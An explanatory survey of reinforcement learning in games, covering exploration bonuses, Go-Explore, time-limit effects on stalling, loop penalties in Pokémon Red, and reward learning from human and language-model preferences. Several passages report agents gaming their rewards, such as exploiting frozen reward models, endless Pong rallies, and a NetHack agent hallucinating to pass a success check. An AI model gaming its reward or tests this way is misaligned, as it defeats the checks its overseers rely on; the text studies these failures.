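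Even when a novelty bonus works as intended, an agent can lose track of the places the bonus has led it to. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. By then the network may have forgotten how to cross the west maze, and the path there no longer earns a bonus because it is familiar. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) calls this problem detachment. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) adds a second problem, derailment, in which the random actions meant for exploring prevent the agent from getting back to a distant place.

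Go-Explore replaces the bonus with an archive of states, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, in the Atari experiments with 100 random actions, each repeating the previous one with a probability of 95%.
4. Add every new kind of state to the archive, along with the moves that led to it. If a state is already there, keep the better route.

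The program groups similar states into cells to keep the archive small. In the simplest version, two screens belong to the same cell if they look the same when shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness. Another version uses hand-made cells based on the character's position and room, and in Montezuma's Revenge also the level and keys. Afterwards, a network trains on the best recorded routes so that it can play even when the game does not go exactly as before.

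The 2018 version of Go-Explore returned to a state by loading a saved copy of the game. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, objected that this made the comparison with earlier methods unfair, since those had to play from the start. The earlier record also came from tests with sticky actions, whereas Go-Explore's tests only varied the number of idle steps at the beginning. He doubted that one could always make a solution robust afterwards. For example, the best policy in an archery game without wind aims at a tiny bullseye worth 100 points, but in strong wind it should aim at a wide one worth 50.

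Lehman and colleagues had written that access to saved states "just makes it faster", and that loading them solved the first level 45 times faster than replaying the recorded moves. But replaying moves also requires a game without randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a better answer by repeating the tests with sticky actions and building a version that never loads a saved state. In that version, a network trained in the randomised game from the beginning learns to travel to a chosen cell by following the best known route.

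| Version | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018, simple cells | 35,410 | no reward found |
| 2018, hand-made cells | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| 2020, simple cells, sticky actions | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2020, hand-made cells, sticky actions | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2020, hand-made cells, no saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The score in the last row, 97,728, removes most of the basis for Irpan's objection, because it is far above both the average human score and the score of every earlier method tested with sticky actions. It is about one-eighteenth of the score with saved states, although it was still rising when training stopped. The version without saved states relied on hand-made cells, so these experiments do not show how well it would do without hand-made cells. With simple cells and saved states, Go-Explore also beat the average human at Skiing, scoring −3,660 against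 −4,336.

### Agent57 and the human baseline

DeepMind's Agent57, also from 2020, kept the exploration bonus. It trains a family of policies that differ in how much they weight the bonus and discount future rewards, and it learns which to use. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) describes it as outperforming the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Ecoffet and colleagues note that Agent57's tests were easier than their own because they were mostly deterministic, without sticky actions.

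Fan also argues that the baseline underestimates what people can do, since it lies far below the human world records. Fan's other criticism is that Agent57 needed 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of continuous play. By 2020, agents could beat an average player at every one of these games, but only with enormous amounts of practice or special access to the game.

### Hard exploration in 2025 and 2026

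Researchers still use Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, now mainly to test whether an agent can explore efficiently and with little help. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the idea of rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. Its agent began to score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. In the same paper, a reimplementation of Never Give Up, the method Agent57 builds on, had found no reward after 50 million steps.

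Hand-coded knowledge of the games is still common. *TopoExplore* (2026) uses Go-Explore's cells for both games and reads the character's room and position from the console's memory. In Pitfall, it lets an episode continue after a lost life because dying moves the player to the left edge of the screen.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that training a policy to chase novelty is inherently wasteful, because the policy has to keep adapting to a reward that changes as places become familiar. Instead, it proposes a tree search guided by uncertainty. It also says exploration with sparse rewards "remains poorly understood".

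Larger games are even harder. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that agents cannot finish Game Boy games through curiosity alone. Its agents received a bonus for screens unlike any in a stored collection, and often learned a single route to one highly rewarded event, such as entering a new map. To find a wider range of behaviour, the researchers ran several successive generations of exploration from the same starting state. The bonus was useful for discovering what the game's mechanics allow.

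### When the bonus fades, and when it does not

A bonus that fades to nothing leaves the game's reward as the only objective, so in the long run it does not change which policy is best. The long run can be very long, however. Suppose an agent can earn c points per step by playing, or visit a nearby state for a bonus of 1/√n. The bonus is larger until

$$n=\frac{1}{c^2}$$

which is 10,000 visits if c is 0.01. A thousand such states could distract the agent for ten million steps. With a bonus of 1/n, the distraction ends after 100 visits per state.

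A novelty bonus can also fade too soon. In the mazes without a goal, the agent rewarded for prediction errors first covered more and more ground, then less and less. Savinov and colleagues point out that in a real task this decline might begin before the agent has found its first reward. Even after finding rewards, an agent may stop collecting them if it did so only for the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that Burda and colleagues trained only on the RND bonus reached scores of up to 6,700 but did not sustain them, because handling the same objects became repetitive.

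In practice, it is hard to tell how fast a bonus fades. RND divides the bonus by a running measure of the size of recent bonus returns to keep its scale steady, which partly offsets the decline. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) changes the method to make it possible to calculate how the bonus shrinks. The calculation assumes that the target's outputs for different states are independent, but the paper acknowledges that this may not be true of similar states.

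A novelty bonus that never fades permanently changes the agent's objective. If the bonuses in an episode always total between 0 and some number B, then, ignoring discounting, a policy that maximises the combined reward gives up at most B points of the game's own reward, because the bonuses could not make up for a larger loss. An agent watching a noisy TV can keep collecting bonuses for as long as the episode lasts, so their total has no upper limit unless the episode's length is limited.

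Bonuses that reset every episode do not fade during training, even when they measure novelty perfectly. Savinov and colleagues tested their agents on a task with plentiful rewards, in which the agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. Plain PPO scored 9.41, and the agent with the reachability bonus scored 9.53. The reference agent, whose bonus was based on its true coordinates, scored 8.97. It sometimes ran around too much and failed to collect all the good objects.

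## Time limits, idle limits and penalties for loops

Shaping rewards and novelty bonuses give an agent a reason to go somewhere. Designers can also target stalling directly by cutting the episode off, penalizing repetition or removing the button the agent uses to stall. Each of these remedies can create a new problem.

### What a cut-off does to value estimates

Most experiments limit episode length. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, one reason is to keep an agent from "wandering in circles forever". Frequent restarts also expose the agent to more varied situations. But if the software records a cut-off as a real ending, the agent's value estimates will be wrong.

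Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent usually cannot observe how much time is left, so episodes seem to end at random. The apparent risk of an episode ending in a given place depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent spends all T steps of every episode at the starting point, the episode seems to end there with probability 1/T on each step, but if it always leaves at once, the starting point seems safe.

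This error can keep an agent stalling. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a goal 80 steps away ends the episode, the limit is 100 steps and γ is 0.99. Walking to the goal costs about 55 points after discounting. Standing still costs 63 if the game really ends at the limit and 100 if it doesn't, so walking is better either way. But suppose a value-based agent has so far stood still, and the software records every cut-off as a real ending. One update in a hundred then assumes that no further costs follow, and the estimate v for standing still settles where

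$$v=-1+0.99\times\tfrac{99}{100}\,v$$

which gives about −50. Standing still now looks cheaper than walking, so the agent goes on doing it. An agent that already walks to the goal never meets the cut-off and doesn't make this mistake.

The right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the game. If it is, as in a match of fixed length, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump to another square for 1 point, after which it loses 1 point on every step until time runs out. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the time left cannot learn this, so its best policy is never to jump.

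If the time limit exists only for training, the learning method should still count the reward it expects after the cut-off, as in the Pong rally interrupted by the clock. The corrected formula in the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* sets the future value to zero only when the episode has "terminated", whereas the old formula did so whenever it was "done". *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this standard practice for methods that learn from stored experience.

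Pardo and colleagues compared three agents on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move cost 1 point, staying put cost nothing, and episodes lasted three steps. The ordinary agent always headed for the nearer goal, even when it could not arrive in time. The agent with a clock headed for the nearer goal only when it had enough time, and otherwise stayed put. The agent that carried its estimates past the time limit headed for the 50 points from everywhere, which is the best policy if the game has no time limit.

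A visible clock changes how the agent behaves near the end of an episode. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent with a clock and 300 steps per episode learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The dive gains distance, but the robot would have fallen if the episode had continued. An agent that kept estimating future reward past the time limit learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, after training on episodes of only 200 steps.

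Continuing the value estimate past the cutoff discourages stalling when each step carries a penalty, because standing still then gets its full value of −100 in the example above. But it encourages stalling when each step earns a reward, since a boat circling for points gets the value of circling forever, however early the experimenter ends the episode.

The method also needs reliable estimates of the rewards beyond the limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids relying on these estimates by continuing play past the nominal limit until the discounted rewards still left out are negligible. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.99, keeping the error below 1 point takes another 459 steps of play.

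Treating time-limit cut-offs as real endings does the most damage when an agent stores old moves and trains on them again. As the agent's behaviour changes, it runs out of time in different places, so the stored endings no longer match its current ones. On a grid where each step lost the agent 1 point, Pardo and colleagues found that a large store of old moves badly slowed learning when the agent treated cut-offs as endings. When the agent instead estimated the rewards it would have received after the cut-off, the size of the store made almost no difference.

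A limit can also depend on progress. Pleines and colleagues gave their Pokémon agents extra steps for every completed event, so an agent that got stuck ran out of time sooner. They did this mainly to protect what the agents had learned. With a fixed limit, all 32 copies of the game would have restarted at the same moment, and training repeatedly on the same stretch could have erased skills needed elsewhere. Training remained unstable even with the flexible limit.

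### Who wins when time runs out

In a two-player game, the designer has to decide what reward each player gets when time runs out. A small soccer game in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) makes the common choice, giving both players 0 if neither has scored after 50 moves. Otherwise, the player that scores gets 1 and the other gets −1. A player that would win only 30% of games played to a goal averages −0.4 if it plays on and 0 if it keeps the ball out of reach until move 50. It therefore does better to stall, like the StarCraft II agent that flew its buildings away.

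*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) scores a timeout as a loss. In its game Run to Goal, two simulated bodies face each other and each tries to reach a goal on the far side. The first to arrive gets 1,000 points and the other loses 1,000. If neither arrives in time, both lose 1,000. A player with a 30% chance of winning expects −400 from playing on and −1,000 from a timeout, so it should play on, as it should even with a 1% chance.

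Intermediate scores are possible too. In RoboSumo, a wrestling game from *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), an agent loses 1,000 points for a draw and 2,000 for a defeat. The table gives the win rate above which an agent does better by playing on than by taking a guaranteed draw or timeout.

| Game | Win | Draw or timeout | Loss | Break-even win rate |
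|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grid soccer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| RoboSumo | 2,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 | 25% |
| Run to Goal | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0% |

These figures leave out discounting. Bansal and colleagues used γ = 0.995, which shrinks a loss 500 steps away to about 8% of its size. A player that expects to lose therefore still gains by delaying the end of the game, even if the timeout counts as a loss. To remove that incentive as well, the designer would have to stop discounting or bring γ much closer to 1.

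Agents have a different incentive when timeouts count as losses but draws do not. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin et al., 2026) tests how well agents built on language models improve at chess and other games. A chess game that reaches the move limit counts as a loss, while an ordinary draw counts as half a win. An agent that cannot win before the limit therefore scores higher by forcing a draw, for instance by repeating moves, than by playing on until the limit.

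Training and testing may also score the same ending differently. Opanowicz (2021), in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents*, trained StarCraft II agents with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus small rewards for mining and for destroying enemy forces. In the tests, draws and games longer than 60 minutes counted as losses. A losing agent could therefore raise its training reward by forcing a draw, which the tests would count as a loss. It would not have to wait 60 minutes, because StarCraft II declares a draw when neither player builds or destroys anything or collects resources for about six minutes. These agents, which had first learned to imitate people, attacked anyway, and one discovered a simple early rush.

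The reward can also depend on how long the game took. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) tested a reward that slides from 1 for an immediate win to 0 for a timeout, and from −1 for an immediate loss to 0. Agents trained this way reached optimal play quickly. Agents trained on plain wins and losses took time to unlearn moves that led to timeouts against a perfect player, and never learned to resist as long as possible in lost positions. But like discounting, the sliding scale can make an agent risk a certain win to finish sooner. A certain win halfway to the limit earns 0.5, while an immediate gamble that wins 80% of the time and loses 20% has an expected reward of 0.6.

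Experimenters can also decide an unfinished game on position. *Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers with Heuristics, Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) describes agents that started from random play and might never have finished a game against themselves. The experimenters stopped games after about 100 moves and gave the win to the player whose pieces had advanced further, or called a draw if the lead was below a threshold. This gave the untrained agents something to learn from, but it also replaced the goal of winning with the goal of being ahead at about move 100, and a player who is ahead then can still lose the full game.

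Experimenters who can choose the games can screen out those that often end in draws. *GameSmith* (2026) describes self-play on computer-generated games, with a score of 0 for a draw. A game qualified only if at least a quarter of the matches between two simple test programs had a winner. Draws then stayed between 3% and 15% of games throughout training.

### SABER and the five-minute idle limit

Time limits can distort test scores as well as training. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* points out that some researchers stopped Atari games after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and is six times higher with the longer limit. Three leading agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all were still playing when time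 ran out. The best published score for Atlantis, 2,311,815 points, was almost certainly a mistake, since it seemed impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

The paper proposes a set of rules called SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning), which lets games run for up to 100 hours. It also compares agents with human world records instead of the usual, much weaker human baseline. The table shows how the time limit affected two agents, Rainbow and an improved version called Rainbow-IQN, across 58 games. A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches the world record.

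| Time allowed | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

The medians barely change because in most games the agents were far too weak for the limit to matter. The means rise considerably because the agents could play a few of the games almost indefinitely. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN survived indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow never did.

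Removing the time limit exposed bugs in the emulator. BattleZone consistently froze, after which more than 20 hours of random button presses neither earned a reward nor ended the game. Yar's Revenge sometimes did the same. A single frozen episode could ruin a whole training run, so SABER ends any episode in which the agent has received no reward for five minutes, or 18,000 frames. This rule also ends episodes in which the agent never presses the fire button to start the game, which would otherwise fill its replay buffer with useless moves.

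SABER's designers did not intend its idle limit to cure stalling. They argue that even with a time limit, agents "still end up learning to do nothing" in Tennis and Pitfall, where waiting scores better than losing points.

An idle limit also doesn't stop an agent that stalls while collecting rewards. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same one repeatedly until the game timed out. Similar loops appeared in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Each bonus restarts the five-minute idle count, so such a loop can continue until the overall time limit, even if that is 100 hours.

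An idle limit may also stop an agent that is making progress. Five minutes is generous for most Atari games, but a strict limit would penalize long searches for a rare reward. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested mistaken cut-offs on models that gather information for up to ten turns. In the experiment, some episodes ended at the third turn although nothing had gone wrong. The more often this happened, the less credit training gave to useful early exploration.

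### Penalizing loops in Pokémon Red

Software has to detect repetition itself to catch agents that keep moving without making progress. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) built such a detector in *PokeRL* for three short tasks from the beginning of Pokémon Red: leaving the player's house, reaching the tall grass outside the town, and winning the first battle against a rival. In early trials, their PPO agents paced between two squares, pressed A repeatedly, or opened menus for no purpose. Some turned on the spot because the game requires one press to turn and another to step. The experimenters fixed this last fault, which was unrelated to the reward, by sending two presses for every move.

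The pacing was probably a sensible response to the reward. In the published design, the agent earns 0.2 points for each square it moves, whether or not the square is new, and 20 points for reaching the grass. A hundred steps back and forth therefore earn as much as the grass does. With γ = 0.999, pacing forever would be worth 200 points. Mudireddy and Patibandla kept the payment for movement and added penalties for repetition, which come from three checks:

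- The software counts the agent's visits to each square. It gives a small penalty after three visits in an episode and a larger one after five.
- It searches the last 20 actions for patterns such as A and B in alternation. A repeated pattern brings a penalty, and breaking out of one brings a small bonus.
- It penalizes the agent for repeatedly coming back to within a short distance of a recent position.

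The agent loses another 0.1 points for pressing the same button three times in a row, and 0.2 more for pressing it more than five times in a row. It gets a tiny bonus if its recent actions include at least four different ones.

Mudireddy and Patibandla compared 1,000 episodes from before the loop detector with 1,000 from after. The share of "loop episodes" fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. They counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one square more than ten times or triggered the pattern check more than 20 times. The penalties apply to these same events, so the drop shows that the agents responded to the penalties, but not that they played better. An agent could avoid being counted by wandering over a wider area. It can run a circuit of 30 squares three times before the visit penalty starts, earning 18 points for movement alone.

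The other main measure, the entropy of the actions, has the same weakness. It measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, and it rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits after the changes, which the paper treats as a gain in exploration efficiency. But an agent pressing its seven buttons completely at random would score 2.81 bits, the maximum. The 1.21 figure is also hard to reconcile with the reported actions. Before the changes, the agent pressed A in 32.1% of its actions, did nothing in 28.4% and moved in 27.2%, with movement rising to 68.2% afterwards. The earlier percentages imply an entropy of at least 1.9 bits, unless the reported figure is an average over shorter stretches of play.

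With the penalties, the agents left the house in about 65% of episodes after 150,000 steps of training, reached the grass in about 60% after 500,000, and won roughly half their battles. The paper gives no success rates for agents trained without the penalties, so it does not show how the penalties affected task completion. It does include a controlled comparison of a different change. Showing the agent a map of the squares it had already visited raised the average number of different squares visited per episode from 34.2 to 48.1 over 300,000 steps.

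The map may also make the penalties easier to learn from. An agent that sees only the screen cannot tell its second visit to a square from its sixth, so the penalty seems random, as a time limit does to an agent without a clock. A map of visited squares shows the agent where it has been, but not how many times.

Mudireddy and Patibandla report that their first, harsher penalties made training collapse, and that making them about ten times smaller solved the problem. The final penalties range from 0.02 to 0.2 points. An untrained agent in a small bedroom cannot avoid crossing the same squares. At 2 points per repeated step, ten such steps would lose it 20 points, more than the 15 it earns for finding the way out, so even most successful episodes would have ended with a negative total.

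Some repetition is also necessary. Pleines and colleagues note that even a short dialogue in Pokémon Red takes at least ten steps to clear. An agent that pressed A ten times to clear it would lose about 1.7 points, if the penalties apply to every further press. *PokeRL* mentions that a person may have to intervene during text dialogues, but doesn't connect this with the penalties.

### Taking buttons away

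Mudireddy and Patibandla also removed Start and Select from the agent's controls, because both led to aimless button pressing. One agent had learned to save the game. With fewer buttons, an agent also finds useful sequences sooner. Cutting the number of actions from nine to seven makes a particular sequence of ten actions about 12 times more likely under random play.

Removing Start does little harm in the three short tasks in *PokeRL*, but it puts most of the game out of reach for an agent meant to finish it. Players open the Start menu to use the move Cut on the tree that blocks the third gym, so an agent without the button could never get past the tree that way. Pleines and colleagues removed only Select and kept Start, so their controls at least allowed it.

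Murphy, whose program left Tetris paused, was reluctant to ban the Start button because pausing had helped the program in Bubble Bobble. He suggested letting the search skip a turn instead, which would give it the same time to search without pausing the game. A ban would have prevented the pause in Tetris, but the program would still have stacked its pieces badly and lost.

An agent that can no longer stall in one way may find another. The Sokoban agent walked in circles while planning. Once it had an option to do nothing, it stood still in many of the same places instead. If a designer removed that option, the agent would probably go back to circling. Banning a button works best when the button has no other use and when stalling without it earns less than playing on.

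A narrower rule can limit repetition without banning the move itself. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an agent for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, that often moved a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one. The game's rules allow this up to a point, but it annoyed human opponents and sometimes led to draws in games the agent could have won. The researchers let the agent make such a threat three times, then blocked further repetition. This limit applied only to the agent, while its opponents followed the normal rules.

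They also made the agent's clock run fast. Stratego ends in a draw if nobody attacks for long enough, and the agent sees a number r that rises from 0 after an attack to 1 at the draw. During matches, the researchers replaced it with

$$r'=1-(1-r)^{\alpha}$$

With α = 2, for example, an agent halfway to a draw would observe 0.75 instead of 0.5. This makes it attack sooner without retraining or a change in reward, but only because it had already learned to act differently near a draw.

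## Demonstrations, chosen starting points and learned rewards

A designer who adds a potential, a bonus or a penalty has to express knowledge of the game as a number. Playing the game well, or recognising good play, is often easier than writing a formula for it. Experimenters have therefore trained agents using recorded games and judgements of the agent's play by people and, later, by language models.

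### Training backwards from one recorded game

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent with the help of one recording. The agent did not imitate the recorded player. It learned from the game's own score with PPO, but its episodes started from situations in the recording, at first close to the end. Training repeats four steps:

1. Load saved states from a short stretch of the recording into 1,024 copies of the game.
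2. Let the agent play on from there, and train it on the points it earns.
3. Compare its points with what the recorded player earned from the same moment onwards.
4. If the agent did at least as well in 20% of the games, move the starting stretch a little earlier.

In the first room, the agent might start one jump away from the key. Once it can make the jump, it starts halfway up the ladder that leads there, then just before the rolling skull, then on the rope. At each stage it has to discover only a short piece of the route, because it has already learned the rest. Training ends when the agent starts at the beginning of the game and no longer needs the recording.

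Salimans and Chen used a "blind cliff walk" to measure the gain from starting an agent near the reward. The walk is a row of N states with two actions in each. One action leads to the next state and the other sends the agent over the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the end. With N = 20, random play reaches it about once in a million tries. An agent that starts one step from the end needs about two tries to find the right move. The starting point then moves back one state at a time, and each new move takes about two more tries, for a total of about 40.

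The number of tries therefore grows linearly with N. But the tries get longer as the starting point moves back, so the number of moves grows with the square of N and is at most 420 here. This probably explains why OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) describes the learning time as linear, while Salimans and Chen, who counted steps, found it quadratic.

Salimans and Chen scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes in their recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge. They were novices and used a tool that let them rewind the game to correct mistakes. After two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500. It picked up more diamonds than they had and used a key that reappears after a while, which they had not known about.

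The agent still depended on the game going much as it had in training. With sticky actions, its average score fell to 10,000. In Gravitar and Pitfall, Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole recording, and OpenAI says some runs on Montezuma's Revenge also failed. Like the first version of Go-Explore, the method needs an emulator that can load saved states. It also needs a recording that reaches the reward.

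Backward training helps when an agent never reaches a reward, and it should also help when an agent has stopped trying because every attempt fails. An agent that starts from a nearly won game of Pommerman wins more than half the time, so it has a reason to keep playing. But the method doesn't change the reward, so any loophole in it remains. In CoastRunners, an agent that started partway through a recorded race could match the recorded player's points by circling in the lagoon. The software would then move the starting point back as though training had gone well.

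### Fitting a reward to choices between clips

If the game's score is the problem, experimenters can train the agent without it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's play and asked which was better. They used these choices to train a neural network, the reward model, to predict a reward for each step, and trained the agent on the predicted rewards. In the Atari experiments, the clips lasted 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps.

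Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips. The model assumes that a person chooses the first clip with probability

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},\qquad R_i=\sum_{t}\hat r\big(o^i_t,a^i_t\big)$$

where r̂ is the predicted reward for an observation o and an action a. If the totals are 2 and 1, the first clip has a 73% chance of being the favourite. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if the person chose the second, in which case training lowers the first total and raises the second. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. To allow for mistakes, the software also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time.

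Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. For an Atari game they used 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours to make. In Enduro, a racing game in which random play seldom overtakes another car, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained with a similar method on the game's own score. The one-legged Hopper robot learned to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

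These choices cannot determine whether each step should bring a small reward or a small penalty, because adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes both totals by the same amount and leaves P unchanged. The difference matters for stalling because, as with the imitation learners, it can decide whether an agent prolongs an episode or ends it early. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero and by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous game.

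### Pong rallies without a winner

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program that knew the game's score made the comparisons, so there were no human errors. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that the agent visits different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the real reward. A Pong agent at first loses far more points than it wins, so the model probably saw few won points and learned only that losing a point is bad. If the fitted reward is −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, rallying forever earns the highest possible reward. The agent would then have no reason to score, and more training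 on this reward would not help.

In the standard version of the method, comparisons continue throughout training but become less frequent. Once long rallies appear, some comparisons pair a clip of a rally with a clip of a won point. The won point is the better clip, so the model learns to reward it. Agents trained this way did nearly as well as agents trained on Pong's real score.

However, continued feedback can correct only what people can see in the clips. A person who watches 1.7 seconds of a rally cannot see that it has lasted ten minutes, and the instructions were to judge only what happens in the clip. Two clips of rallies look equally good, so the correction depends on the agent still winning an occasional point, which gives people a better clip to compare with the rallies.

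### Reward models that agents learned to exploit

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations with comparisons between pairs of gameplay clips. Their agent first imitated a few games recorded by an expert, then trained on rewards from a model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. In most experiments, a program picked the better clip according to the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone, because two clips without any reward give no basis for preferring one.

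The table gives average scores for seven of the nine games. The agents in the last two columns used the same learning method and demonstrations. The model in the third column also learned from automatic comparisons that favoured the expert's clips over the agent's.

| Game | Expert's recorded games | Agent with learned reward | Agent with real reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
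| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze the model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The results were never significantly better than with a model that was still being trained, and they were much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. The models matched the real reward less well over short intervals than over long ones, and Ibarz and colleagues think agents could exploit this imprecise timing.

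The original agents had trained alongside these same models without getting stuck in such exploits. While feedback continued, exploits appeared in new clips, and further comparisons corrected the model. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploits only with frozen models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training too. The finished models were accurate mainly for the kinds of play their original agents had shown, and a new agent trained from scratch could play in other ways.

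Some faults came from the human judges. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips where the character died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes benefit from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. The judges also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. More feedback from the same judges would not necessarily fix these faults, because the model had learned what they preferred.

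Hiding the ends of episodes caused a problem in Seaquest. The submarine has to surface for oxygen, but the agent never learned to do so. Running out of air brought only a small penalty, and staying down gave the agent extra time to shoot enemies. The comparisons also didn't capture how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting. Choosing 100 points over 10 produces the same label as choosing 11 over 10, so comparisons lose some of the same information as clipping.

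An agent that learns from comparisons does not see the game's score, so it cannot learn to exploit loopholes in it, but the reward model can have new loopholes. The experimenter can correct these as they appear if someone keeps watching the agent and knows what good play looks like.

### Motif and the imagined oracle

Judgements by a language model are much cheaper than human ones. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used them to train agents for NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. NetHack shows a short text message, such as "The door opens.", on 10% to 20% of screens. The researchers collected messages from games played by an ordinary agent and had Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compare them in pairs, choosing either message or neither. They then fitted a reward model to about 500,000 pairs using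 the same formula as Christiano and colleagues.

Llama 2 did not play the game or see the screen, but its general knowledge made it favour messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which often lead to progress later. Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself.

The software divides the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it has appeared in the episode. The second appearance earns an eighth as much as the first, and the tenth earns a thousandth as much. Repeating one message forever therefore earns only about 1.2 times the reward for seeing it once. Without this rule, the agents got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured interacting with objects such as armour and weapons, as a good player would, but the agent's controls did not include the necessary actions.

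In the hardest task, the agent received 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. When Klissarov and colleagues combined the task's reward with the one from Motif, the agent succeeded in about 30% of episodes, but it almost never went beyond the first level. It waited, sometimes for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed the mold, ate it, then stayed close to another monster without attacking. While the character hallucinates, monsters take on the appearance of other creatures. If one looked like the oracle, the software counted the task as complete.

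The loophole was in the hand-written test for success, not in the reward from the language model. An agent trained on the 50 points alone did not find it, probably because it could not survive long enough. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive and fight, which made it able to exploit the loophole. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward by itself led to acceptable behaviour. When they reworded the instructions to Llama 2 but kept essentially the same meaning, the agent instead went down into the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

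They also changed the test so that success during a hallucination no longer counted. The agent still found the oracle in some episodes, though less often. The change removed the loophole, but it was an ordinary code fix, and someone first had to notice the problem by watching the agent.

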